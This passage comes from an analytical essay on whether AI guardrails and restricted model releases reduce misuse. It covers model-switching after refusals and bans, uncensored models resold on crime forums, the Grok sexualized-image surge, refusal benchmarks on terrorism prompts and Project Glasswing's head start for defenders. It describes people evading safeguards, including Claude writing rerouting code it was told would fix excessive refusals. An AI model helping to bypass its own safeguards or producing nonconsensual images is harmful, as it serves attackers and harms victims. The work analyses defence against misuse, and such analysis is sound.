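| Researcher working on bird flu | Filters on the stronger Claude models | Used two of the weakest Claude models |
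| Alibaba, copying Claude's reasoning | Ban on a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | Moved to a second pool of accounts |
| Z.ai, copying models' hacking skills | Safeguards on Claude Fable | Used Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American model |
| Spanish-speaking hacker | Refusals | Used an uncensored model |

None of the five stopped, but that is partly because people who give up leave nothing to report. Only the hacker is known to have moved to an unguarded model. Anthropic does not say whether the "more permissive" models used by the virologists' platform were open-weight.

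Z.ai and Alibaba were engaged in what Anthropic calls illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting answers from another company's model to train one's own. Z.ai staff chose their substitutes specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker, which shows that a strong guardrail can drive people away. But criminals may choose differently. Z.ai needed training data from a model that was better at hacking than its own, so an ordinary open-weight model would have been of little use to it.

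The bird flu case shows how a guardrail can reduce harm without stopping anyone. The researcher was planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals, which could help people spot a pandemic early or start one. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm. Its filters blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that their help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic is assessing its own filters here, but its judgement fits the limited abilities of those older models.

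Attackers can use different tools for different tasks. After the ban, the operator of the virologists' platform changed it so that only biology requests went to other models. Claude continued to do the other work and wrote much of the code that redirected the requests, which the operator had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals. A Chinese military researcher ran a private model alongside Claude while building software to select targets for jamming. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a national phone surveillance system that runs on local models. Someone who combines tools loses quality only on the requests that the better model refuses, so a guardrail hinders them less than a complete change of model would.

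### Services sold as uncensored

Criminals can rent an unguarded model from other criminals instead of running one themselves. On August 24, 2026, the security company Sophos spotted an advertisement for a service called Luciferus on the hacking forum Exploit, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*. The advertised price was $35 to $75 a month, while the service's own website listed prices of $22 to about $47. When Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control another person's computer, it supplied the code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so they could not confirm that it works.

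The seller presents Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking, which means tricking a guarded model into complying. A jailbreak can stop working whenever the developer fixes the weakness it exploits, and Markovic notes that a service that never had safeguards lasts longer. The sales pitch is a small piece of evidence that guardrails inconvenience criminals, who would have little reason to pay for an unguarded model if guardrails were easy to get past.

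The seller also claims to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that Luciferus uses Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family. It thinks many such services are adapted open-weight models, or just someone else's model with special instructions added. If Luciferus does run on Qwen, Alibaba can do nothing about it. ThreatDown, another security company, found in August 2026 that a service called Kriminal.ai was reselling access to Grok, which is a closed model. The developer of a closed model can filter the requests that a reseller passes on. It can also cut off all the reseller's customers at once by banning the reseller's accounts, at least until the reseller gets new ones.

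Buyers can't easily tell which sort of service they have. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Claude login details. Moonshot did the reverse, forwarding almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as the work of its own Kimi models. DeepSeek did something similar, so an American company could read requests from people who thought they were using a Chinese company's model, including engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau.

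### What detection and bans achieve

When a model runs as a service, a blocked request can be the developer's first clue that somebody is preparing an attack. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request involving a research funding application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The work was meant for a military research institute, so Anthropic looked further and discovered the platform for virologists, which served dozens of researchers in countries where Claude is not available. Anthropic told other affected AI companies and government authorities.

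Anthropic found most of the cases through its own monitoring, though some began with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's warning about a repeat offender on OpenAI's own service led Anthropic to a network posting fake grassroots opinion in Kenya. When someone moves from one closed service to another, the second company may therefore already know about them.

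AI companies can also detect misuse before it does harm. Social media companies usually notice a propaganda campaign once it is circulating, whereas an AI company may see people writing it. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and closed the account before the sites had gained a real audience. It is hard to judge how much the ban limited their reach, because Anthropic observes that such campaigns often fail to attract readers.

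Bans stop determined attackers only briefly. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days under new identities, and a propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Stolen keys make bans harder to enforce because the developer must first distinguish the thief from the paying customer, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no record of their requests. Requests from the virologists' platform were covered by such an agreement.

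A ban also does not disable anything the attacker has already built. Mali's surveillance system can monitor about 25 million SIM cards, and Anthropic acknowledges that closing the consultant's account did not affect the installed product. The engineers in Yemen had already built a simulator that works without Claude.

Even so, each time attackers return, they need money, time or a new identity, and investigators get another chance to recognize a pattern. In the Bangladesh case, Anthropic expected the propagandist to try again and built a detector for that style of work. These benefits would disappear if attackers went straight to private models.

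### What nobody observes

No one knows how many attackers have done so. Anthropic sees people who use Claude, while Google sees people who use Gemini and whatever Mandiant finds after a break-in. Sophos can read what criminals advertise on a forum, but it can't count the people who download Qwen without mentioning it. Talos saw only attackers who carelessly left their files in public, and they are probably less skilled on average than the rest.

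Nearly all of this evidence undercounts private use, because AI companies report the attackers they detect on their own services. If they detected 20 criminal groups, they would publish the same 20 cases whether five other groups were using private models or five thousand were. The cases are good evidence that many serious attackers use closed models, but they don't show what share use unguarded ones or what share switch after a refusal.

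The companies also have an interest in how they present their findings. Anthropic gains from showing that it catches dangerous people and from publicizing the conduct of Chinese competitors. Cisco, Google, ReliaQuest and Sophos sell security products, so they have an interest in making attackers' use of AI sound alarming. These interests are a reason to distrust sweeping statements about what "attackers" now do, but not to dismiss the individual cases, several of which outsiders had already partly documented.

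The evidence from Claude is also somewhat old. Anthropic's cases end in August 2026, and many began when the best open-weight models were much weaker than they are now. A hacker who chose Claude in the spring because no free model was nearly as good might well choose differently today.

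## Casual and low-skill misuse

Many people who misuse AI are less determined than the virologists' platform operator and the propagandist in Bangladesh, who kept coming back after bans. Someone may be angry with an ex-girlfriend for an evening, or want to make friends laugh, and already have a chatbot open on their phone. If the chatbot refuses, they might look for another tool, but they might also lose interest, feel ashamed or never find out that another tool exists.

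In the formula for harm averted, this is a claim that *s*, the share who switch, is low for casual misusers. It can be low even if the other tool is just as good, because a small obstacle is enough to stop someone whose impulse fades before they get round it.

### The Grok images

The closest thing to a natural experiment involves sexualized images of real people. "Nudify" websites, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, were well established by 2025. Indicator, a publication about online deception, counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. That December, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, added image editing to its chatbot Grok, which has a public account on Musk's social network X. Anyone could reply to a woman's photo with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the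 same thread.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the older way of making a sexualized image of someone into four steps: find a tool, upload a photo of the target, generate the image in private, and post it somewhere. Grok reduced these steps to a single reply. TechSpot pointed out that Grok was also free, whereas nudify apps usually charge.

On December 31 Elon Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The New York Times reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to pick out pictures of women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They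 conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images Grok posted in that period, or 1.8 million, were sexual.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, which suggests a total of about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center's figure is higher partly because it included men and children and counted anyone in swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, which suggests a total of more than 23,000.

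Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a third count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Over 24 hours, she found about 6,700 suggestive or nudified images an hour. Indicator reported 6,700 as the total for the whole day, but the hourly figure fits the other evidence much better. It is equivalent to about 160,000 images a day, compared with 200,000 for the Times estimate and around 270,000 for the Center's.

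Nobody knows how many of these images were made without consent. The Center did not look at the original photos or the requests, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Indicator also noticed adult performers asking Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention. Still, the scale was new, since MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted only 43,000 at its peak in 2023.

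### What happened after X added restrictions

X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on January 8 and 9. On January 14 it announced a technical block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Three research groups took measurements that bear on the effect of these restrictions. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published its first results in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and a follow-up two weeks later, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research charity, counted requests rather than images in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Fontana and colleagues began collecting conversations in February.

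| What they measured | Before or during the surge | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing (AI Forensics) | 53%, December 25 to January 1 | Below 10%, January 13 to 14 |
| Posts asking Grok to change a woman's appearance (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) | More than 214,000 in about two weeks, up to January 11 | 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March |
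| Share of image conversations in which Grok made a sexual image of a real person on request (Fontana and colleagues) | Not measured | About 3%, February 19 to March 27 |

Fontana and colleagues found that Grok had not stopped producing what people asked for. The Institute remarked that it seemed to have stopped, but Fontana and colleagues looked much more closely. They gathered two million public conversations and were able to examine 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 as abusive, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. The user claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of these.

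A small group was responsible for much of the remaining abuse. Of the 839 users involved, 170 had made more than one such request, and they accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth. We would expect this pattern if a paywall and an imperfect filter had deterred casual users but not persistent ones. But nobody did the same analysis for January, so a few users may have accounted for just as large a share then.

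Conger and colleagues found that after the block, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In the later conversations, users asked for an open button, a sheer fabric or a different pose, and often attached a picture of the costume they wanted. A filter that examines only the words can miss such requests because their wording can seem innocent.

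Neither the rise nor the fall in requests has one clear cause. Grok could already edit images in the nine days before the surge. No one has shown that its guardrails changed on December 31, but that day the site's owner made a public joke of the image editing. The surge therefore shows what people will do when an abuse is easy, visible and fashionable at once, and it doesn't isolate the effect of ease. As for the fall, Indicator predicted in early January, before the technical block, that the requests would "probably peter out" as the trend passed. AI Forensics took its second measurement on the day of the block's announcement or the day before, so the paywall, unannounced safeguards and boredom are all possible causes of the drop it found.

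Nobody knows where the requesters went, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. Grok's own app remained free when X introduced its paywall, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). AI Forensics found that the app and website would produce far more explicit pictures than the X account, including full nudity. Outsiders cannot count the images people make there in private. The Institute recorded 161 million visits to the ten most popular nudify sites from December to February, but did not break them down by month. That total is far above Indicator's figure for October, but the Institute used a different list that included face-swapping sites and some general image editors, so the difference does not show whether Grok's former users moved to these sites. The share of misuse that the restrictions deterred is unknown, so it cannot be weighed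 against their drawbacks.

Even if everyone had switched to a private tool, some of the harm would probably have gone away. The Institute found that a common motive was to humiliate the woman in public, and people typically made their requests underneath her own picture, where she and her followers would see the result. Someone who uses a nudify site has to post the image on X afterward, from an account that X can ban. For public humiliation, the usefulness of the substitute (*r*) is therefore below 1, even if the picture is just as good.

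### Displacement outside AI

Criminologists have spent decades studying whether people who are blocked in one place offend in another. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder to commit, for instance through better locks or lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations that could show whether crime had moved to another place, time, target or method. Displacement appeared in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell where nobody had added protection. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the two amounts, the crime displaced tended to be less than the crime prevented.

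The 26% is the share of observations in which researchers saw any displacement, so it can't be used as a value for *s*. Researchers also usually look for displaced crime in neighbouring streets, and would miss a burglar who crossed the city or took up fraud. But the review is strong evidence that not everyone who is blocked goes elsewhere.

Suicide gives a starker example. In 1963 household gas, which then contained carbon monoxide, accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Over the following years suppliers switched to gas that contained almost none, for reasons unrelated to suicide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, followed the national death records through the change. By 1975 suicides by gas had almost disappeared and the yearly total had fallen from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicide was becoming more common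 in most other European countries. Yearly suicides by gas fell by roughly 2,300, and those by all other methods rose by only about 300. This was not a controlled experiment, but it is hard to think of another change in Britain over those years that would have removed one method so completely and left the rest nearly level.

Most people in that crisis did not turn to another method, although others were available, so it is at least plausible that many people with a much weaker motive give up when a chatbot refuses. But software differs in several ways. The gas changed in nearly every home in the country, whereas a guardrail on one model doesn't change the others. The other methods of suicide were different acts that a person might fear more, while another website produces the same picture for about a dollar. Nudify sites also advertise and pay commission to people who send them customers,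 but no company would have gained by steering people towards other methods of suicide.

Evidence from the internet is less encouraging. The deepfake pornography site MrDeepfakes shut down in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened next on three other sites that host such material in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They estimated how much activity each site's deepfake section would have had without these events, using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the site's other pornography sections that had closely tracked the deepfake section until then.

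On the first site, people added 737 more posts a week than expected, and 111 more contributors became active each week. The second site's section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts a week, though two related sections showed no clear change. A request board on the forum 4chan gained almost 3,300 posts a week. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on that board and found that 86% asked for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

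Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved the activity around without reducing it. Their estimates may overstate the movement, because AI image tools improved throughout 2025, which would have increased the number of fakes but not of ordinary pornography. Activity on the first site also began to climb in March, before either event. Still, the finding is difficult to dismiss, and it fits the distinction between casual and determined people. Members of a specialist forum have already sought it out and know where else to look, while someone who typed a request under a photo on X because others were doing it may not know of any alternatives.

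### How often the guardrails fail

A guardrail can put off a casual misuser only if it makes the model refuse. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), published in July by the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports a test of whether models refuse requests for help with terrorism. The comparison with web searches comes from the same benchmark. The non-profit put almost 2,500 English prompts to 27 models, covering 26 of about 150 ways it thinks terrorists could misuse AI. Each prompt was a single question, and the testers did not argue with refusals or use tricks to get round them.

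About a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began by refusing but then supplied the content anyway. Two of the 27 models were the stripped ones that complied with nearly everything, which raises the overall rate of usable help a little. If each model answered about the same number of prompts, the other 25 still gave usable help roughly a quarter of the time.

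Tech Against Terrorism regards these figures as a minimum, because a persistent user would get more from the models by trying again. The figures could be closer to the real rate for casual misusers, who may well ask only once.

The models varied widely. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The two stripped models and two from the French company Mistral came last. Tech Against Terrorism published this ranking without a score for each model, so the size of the gaps is unclear. The average also doesn't describe what most people would encounter, because most of the models were open-weight and many of those have few public users. But in another test, eight out of ten popular chatbots helped testers posing as teenagers plan attacks, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety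 Tests*.

Models complied with 17% of requests that openly stated a harmful purpose, but with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research. Someone who admits a harmful purpose will therefore usually be refused. But lying about it takes no technical skill, and a refusal may prompt them to try it.

Refusals also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting a gun. An attacker with little skill is more likely to use a knife or a gun than a homemade bomb, so the guardrails were weakest on some of the subjects this group would ask about. But using a knife takes far less advice than making a bomb, so refusing those requests would have prevented less.

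### Small harms and easier apps

A sceptic can accept that guardrails stop many casual misusers but still doubt that this matters, arguing that each of them does little damage and that they will soon have easy-to-use unguarded apps anyway.

The point about damage is largely right for hacking, where a few skilled groups can do more harm than thousands of dabblers, but it is wrong for sexual images, where ordinary users produced millions of abusive images in little more than a week. The harm to each victim is also substantial. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 victims of image-based abuse, who described immediate distress, isolation and a lasting break in their lives. The point doesn't fit terrorism well either, because an unskilled person can kill. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which someone used AI to help with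 an extremist plot or mass violence, though the count does not show that any of the attacks would have failed without it.

The point that easier apps are available is harder to answer. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites that would make sexualized images from a photo of a real person. Together they had about 40 million visitors a month. Many gave new users a few free images, and some then charged as little as $1 each. Two of the 163 sites accessible in Britain checked that users were adults. A quarter of the visits to the top ten came from ordinary web searches. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reported that searches in Apple's and Google's app stores led to apps that could undress a woman in a photo within moments.

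Yet most of this was already in place when Grok's users made their millions of images. If a cheap, easily found website were as tempting as a free reply button, the people who turned to Grok would already have been using one, and the surge would have been smaller. Musk's publicity explains part of the surge, but probably not all of it. Having to find a site, trust it with a photo and perhaps a payment, and then post the result seems to have held back a good many people.

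Apps that are easy for casual users to find are also easy for other companies to find and remove. By June 2026, the Institute's searches of the two app stores no longer found the nudify apps that had appeared there in March. Graphika's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* describes the services as tenacious and good at adapting to such measures, so many will return under other names. But a service that has to stay hidden is less useful to someone acting on impulse. The same applies to the uncensored chatbots that criminals rent to one another, since a curious teenager would first have to find the forum that advertises them.

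The protection will probably weaken fastest for images and simple fraud, because a small, cheap model is good enough for both and almost anyone can build an app around one. It should last longer for tasks that need a very large model. A popular service could also undo much of the protection at once by failing to maintain its own guardrails. Grok's users already had the tool in an app they opened every day, so they did not have to find an obscure website or learn to run a model.

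## The head start a restricted release gives defenders

A guardrail on a closed model may hold back a determined hacker only for the four to seven months that open-weight models take to catch up. During this head start, defenders have a capability that attackers can't match. If they use the closed model to repair their software in that time, the protection can last after open-weight models catch up.

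The formula for harm averted omits this benefit because it treats *h*, the harm each misuser can do, as fixed. A successful head start lowers *h*, even for attackers who never use the guarded model, because they can't exploit a flaw that has been repaired.

A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urges governments to prepare, mainly by tightening the security of their systems, for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Claude Mythos 5 on their desk. Someone who accepts this can still want a delay, since tightening security takes time.

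### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this on a large scale with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026, but had decided not to release to the public. AI models had been finding software flaws for some time, but Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into working pieces of an attack and link them into a complete attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, give this ability as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

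Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organizations, many of which build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. It later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic's May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that no company, Anthropic included, yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. Anthropic therefore limited who could use it. When it later released Claude Fable 5 to the public, it kept Mythos, the version without the cybersecurity safeguards, for vetted organizations, as Baptista and Chen reported. From then on, the head start depended partly on Fable's guardrails, because anyone could use a version of the same model.

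In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available within six to twelve months, but it took about three. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights about two weeks later, a little under five months after Glasswing began. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Z.ai also gave selected security partners a brief head start through early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

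The head start for finding flaws was shorter than for exploiting them, and may not have existed at all. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2, which anyone could download from June 13, performed roughly as well as Mythos on targeted tests of finding flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) flatly denied that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

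If they are right, defenders could have done much of the searching with other tools, and Glasswing mainly got them started. There is still a case for a restricted release, because a defender can usually repair a flaw without building an attack on it. Attackers needed the ability to build attacks more than defenders did, and they lacked it until late August.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

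By May 22, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed in total. It holds back details until users have widely installed the fixes, since a published flaw shows attackers where to look. The clearest figure comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches.

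More is known about open-source software, which has public code and is often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Independent security firms checked most of a first batch of 1,752 and confirmed 1,094 as serious. By May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75.

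Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number: it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get, some fixes go out without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. Several told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic's staff and outside firms also had to reproduce each flaw and write it up before reporting it, so most of the suspected flaws had not yet been checked.

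Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, rechecked Anthropic's public records as the project approached five months, around when GLM-5.3's weights came out. The figures below cover Anthropic's open-source findings of every severity.

| Open-source findings | May 22 | Nearly five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
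| Fixed | 97 | 202 in Anthropic's ledger, 421 on its dashboard |

Anthropic's two records conflict, and Garrity could not reconcile them. Depending on which is right, maintainers had fixed 8% to 17% of the flaws reported to them, and under 2% of everything Mythos had flagged. Schneier on Security had already complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

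These percentages make the effort look worse than it was, because many of the suspected flaws are not worth fixing. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger lists as fixed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws.

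Including those in Firefox, the public record shows at most about 700 fixes before attackers could download a comparable model. The true number is probably much higher, because companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers can handle outside reports. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But Glasswing's partners have not published a total, so outsiders can't tell how many of their 10,000 flaws they fixed.

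Even after defenders fix old flaws, attackers can learn about newer ones from the fixes published for them. Epoch's attacks on Firefox started from newly published fixes, so Mozilla's 271 earlier repairs could not prevent them. A head start can clear a backlog of flaws, but after it ends defenders also have to get each new fix to users before attackers can use it to develop an attack.

### The odds of finishing first

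Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that a restricted release produces a real head start. Defenders must have their protection in place before attackers get an adequate substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone:

**chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

Defenders put protection in place at rate μ (mu). If μ is 2 per year, they take half a year on average. Capable attackers get a substitute at rate λ (lambda), which covers every route, including theft, resold access and a rival's open-weight model. The restricted period lasts τ (tau) years, and e is a constant, about 2.718.

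The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if there were no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the restricted period ends. Multiplying them gives the chance that defenders finish first and before the period ends.

In Commey's slow example, μ = 0.5, λ = 4 and τ = 1, so defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the developer restricts the model for a year. The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the bracket is 0.989, which gives a chance of 11.0%. Restricting the model forever would raise this only to 11.1%. A year-long restriction achieves very little when attackers are eight times as fast as defenders.

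A faster example uses μ = 2.5, Commey's baseline value, with λ = 2.4 and τ = five months, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Both sides then need about five months on average. The fraction is 0.51 and the bracket is 0.87, and multiplying them gives a chance of 44%. The table shows how changing each number on its own affects this chance.

| Example | Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Restricted period | Chance of success |
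|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| Fast | 4.8 months | 5 months | 5 months | 44% |
| Fast, restricted for twice as long | 4.8 months | 5 months | 10 months | 50% |
| Fast, defenders twice as quick | 2.4 months | 5 months | 5 months | 64% |
| Fast, defenders as slow as in the slow example | 2 years | 5 months | 5 months | 12% |
| Fast, restricted for two weeks | 4.8 months | 5 months | 2 weeks | 9% |

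Doubling the defenders' speed helps far more than doubling the length of the restriction, because a longer restriction doesn't stop attackers from finding a substitute elsewhere. The last row suggests that Z.ai's two weeks with its security partners could have achieved little on their own.

All these rates are assumptions. The open-source results look closer to the slow value of μ, 0.5, than to the fast one. At the slow value, defenders would have fixed 19% of flaws after five months, while maintainers had fixed at most 17% of those reported to them. The comparison is rough because maintainers had known about many of the flaws for much less than five months and some of the reports were mistaken. Large companies repairing their own products may well be near the fast value.

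The formula also assumes that attackers are as likely to get a substitute in the first week as in any later one. That is reasonable for theft, but open-weight models arrive more predictably. If it were certain that attackers would have nothing comparable for the full five months, the defenders' chance in the fast example would be 65%. But Commey also leaves out fixes that don't work and leaks from the chosen partners, both of which would lower the defenders' chance.

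Commey wants developers to record which defenders get access and how long they take to put protection in place. Without such records, he argues, outsiders can't tell a head start from "privileged access that never became protection". The public evidence still leaves this doubt about Glasswing.

### How long the restricted period should be

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the timing of a release as a game with three players. An AI developer chooses how many weeks defenders alone have access to its new model. A defender and an attacker then race over one or more software flaws for 48 weekly rounds, each attempting one step per round. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the fix once it is out.

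A better model raises the chance that a step succeeds in a given week. Nobody can observe these chances directly, so Landolt and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-5.1, play five kinds of security expert and estimate the chances from published test results. By those estimates, a defender with Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks on average to ship a fix. An attacker with Mythos Preview needs about seven weeks to build an exploit, but one with only its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly twelve. Equal access therefore favors the attacker, who has fewer steps, and a restricted release puts the defender slightly ahead.

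Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, but hardly benefit when both sides get a better one. When they gave both sides successively stronger models, from GPT-4o up to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and the defenders' losses barely changed. Keeping a new model from everyone did not help either, because it left both sides equally equipped. For the same reason, a guardrail that refuses both sides gives defenders no head start. The developer also needs a way to give defenders access, as Anthropic did with its chosen partners.

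In the game with two flaws to fix, the best restricted period for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than an immediate public release would. With only one flaw, the best period was 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues reran the one-flaw game many times with different estimates of what the models could do. For each of the four successive model releases they studied, some restricted period was the best choice in 80% to 95% of runs.

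Glasswing had about 20 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out. That is close to the estimated best length of 24 weeks, but the match means little. The estimate depends heavily on how much the developer and the public lose from delay, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume because no public data exist. They also modelled at most three flaws, whereas most of Glasswing's partners found hundreds. Adding a second flaw doubled the best length, so a realistic number of flaws might well make it much longer.

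The developer in the game also has more control than a real one, because attackers get the new model only when the developer releases it. In 2026, Z.ai, a competitor, published a comparable model, and Anthropic had no say in the date. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work. Their results can therefore help a developer judge how much time defenders need, but Commey's λ is the better guide to how much time defenders are likely to get.

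### Lambert's doubt, and the reply

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on October 6 that the restriction had mattered much less than people thought. If Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, he wrote, the world "would have been more or less fine". He thought hacking incidents would have increased, but that this would have sped up existing trends rather than created a new kind of danger. His evidence was GLM-5.3, a model about as capable as Mythos. People had been able to download it for over a month, and he saw little public sign that much had changed.

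Lambert was answering dramatic warnings such as one from Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". Lambert treated such warnings as testable predictions and thought events were proving them wrong. He had been less confident in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, where he called an open-weight model at Mythos's level a more nuanced case than earlier scares because the danger to computer systems was real and present.

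Later in October, a run of critical flaws emerged in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. People began to call the month Black October. On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a costly, forced change in how the industry handles software, and that some people in AI safety had described the problem reasonably. He still held that finding a flaw is only one step towards harm. Epoch's attack on Firefox, for example, works only if the victim visits the attacker's website.

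Lambert draws a conclusion about April from what happened in September, but software makers spent the months between fixing flaws, which may be why little happened. Fasano and colleagues say in their September 29 post that Glasswing let defenders find flaws before attackers had similar models. They do not claim that this explains why little happened, and nobody has shown that it does.

The reply is logically sound, since April could have been disastrous even though September was quiet. But the small number of known fixes makes it harder to accept as an account of what happened. When GLM-5.3 arrived, maintainers had not fixed most of the flaws reported to them, and Anthropic had not yet reported thousands of others. An attacker who needed only an unfixed flaw and a capable model would have had plenty of flaws to choose from. The reply is more convincing for the partners' products, because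 an attack on a major browser or cloud service would do far more damage than one on an obscure open-source project. However, the partners have not published how many of the flaws in those products they had fixed.

The calm could also have explanations other than patching. A month is a short time to set up a serious operation with an unfamiliar model, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. Attackers may also have used GLM-5.3 without anyone identifying it. Epoch AI reports a related argument from sceptics, who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI could refuse requests and watch for misuse. Its launch therefore doesn't show what would have happened if Mythos's weights had been published.

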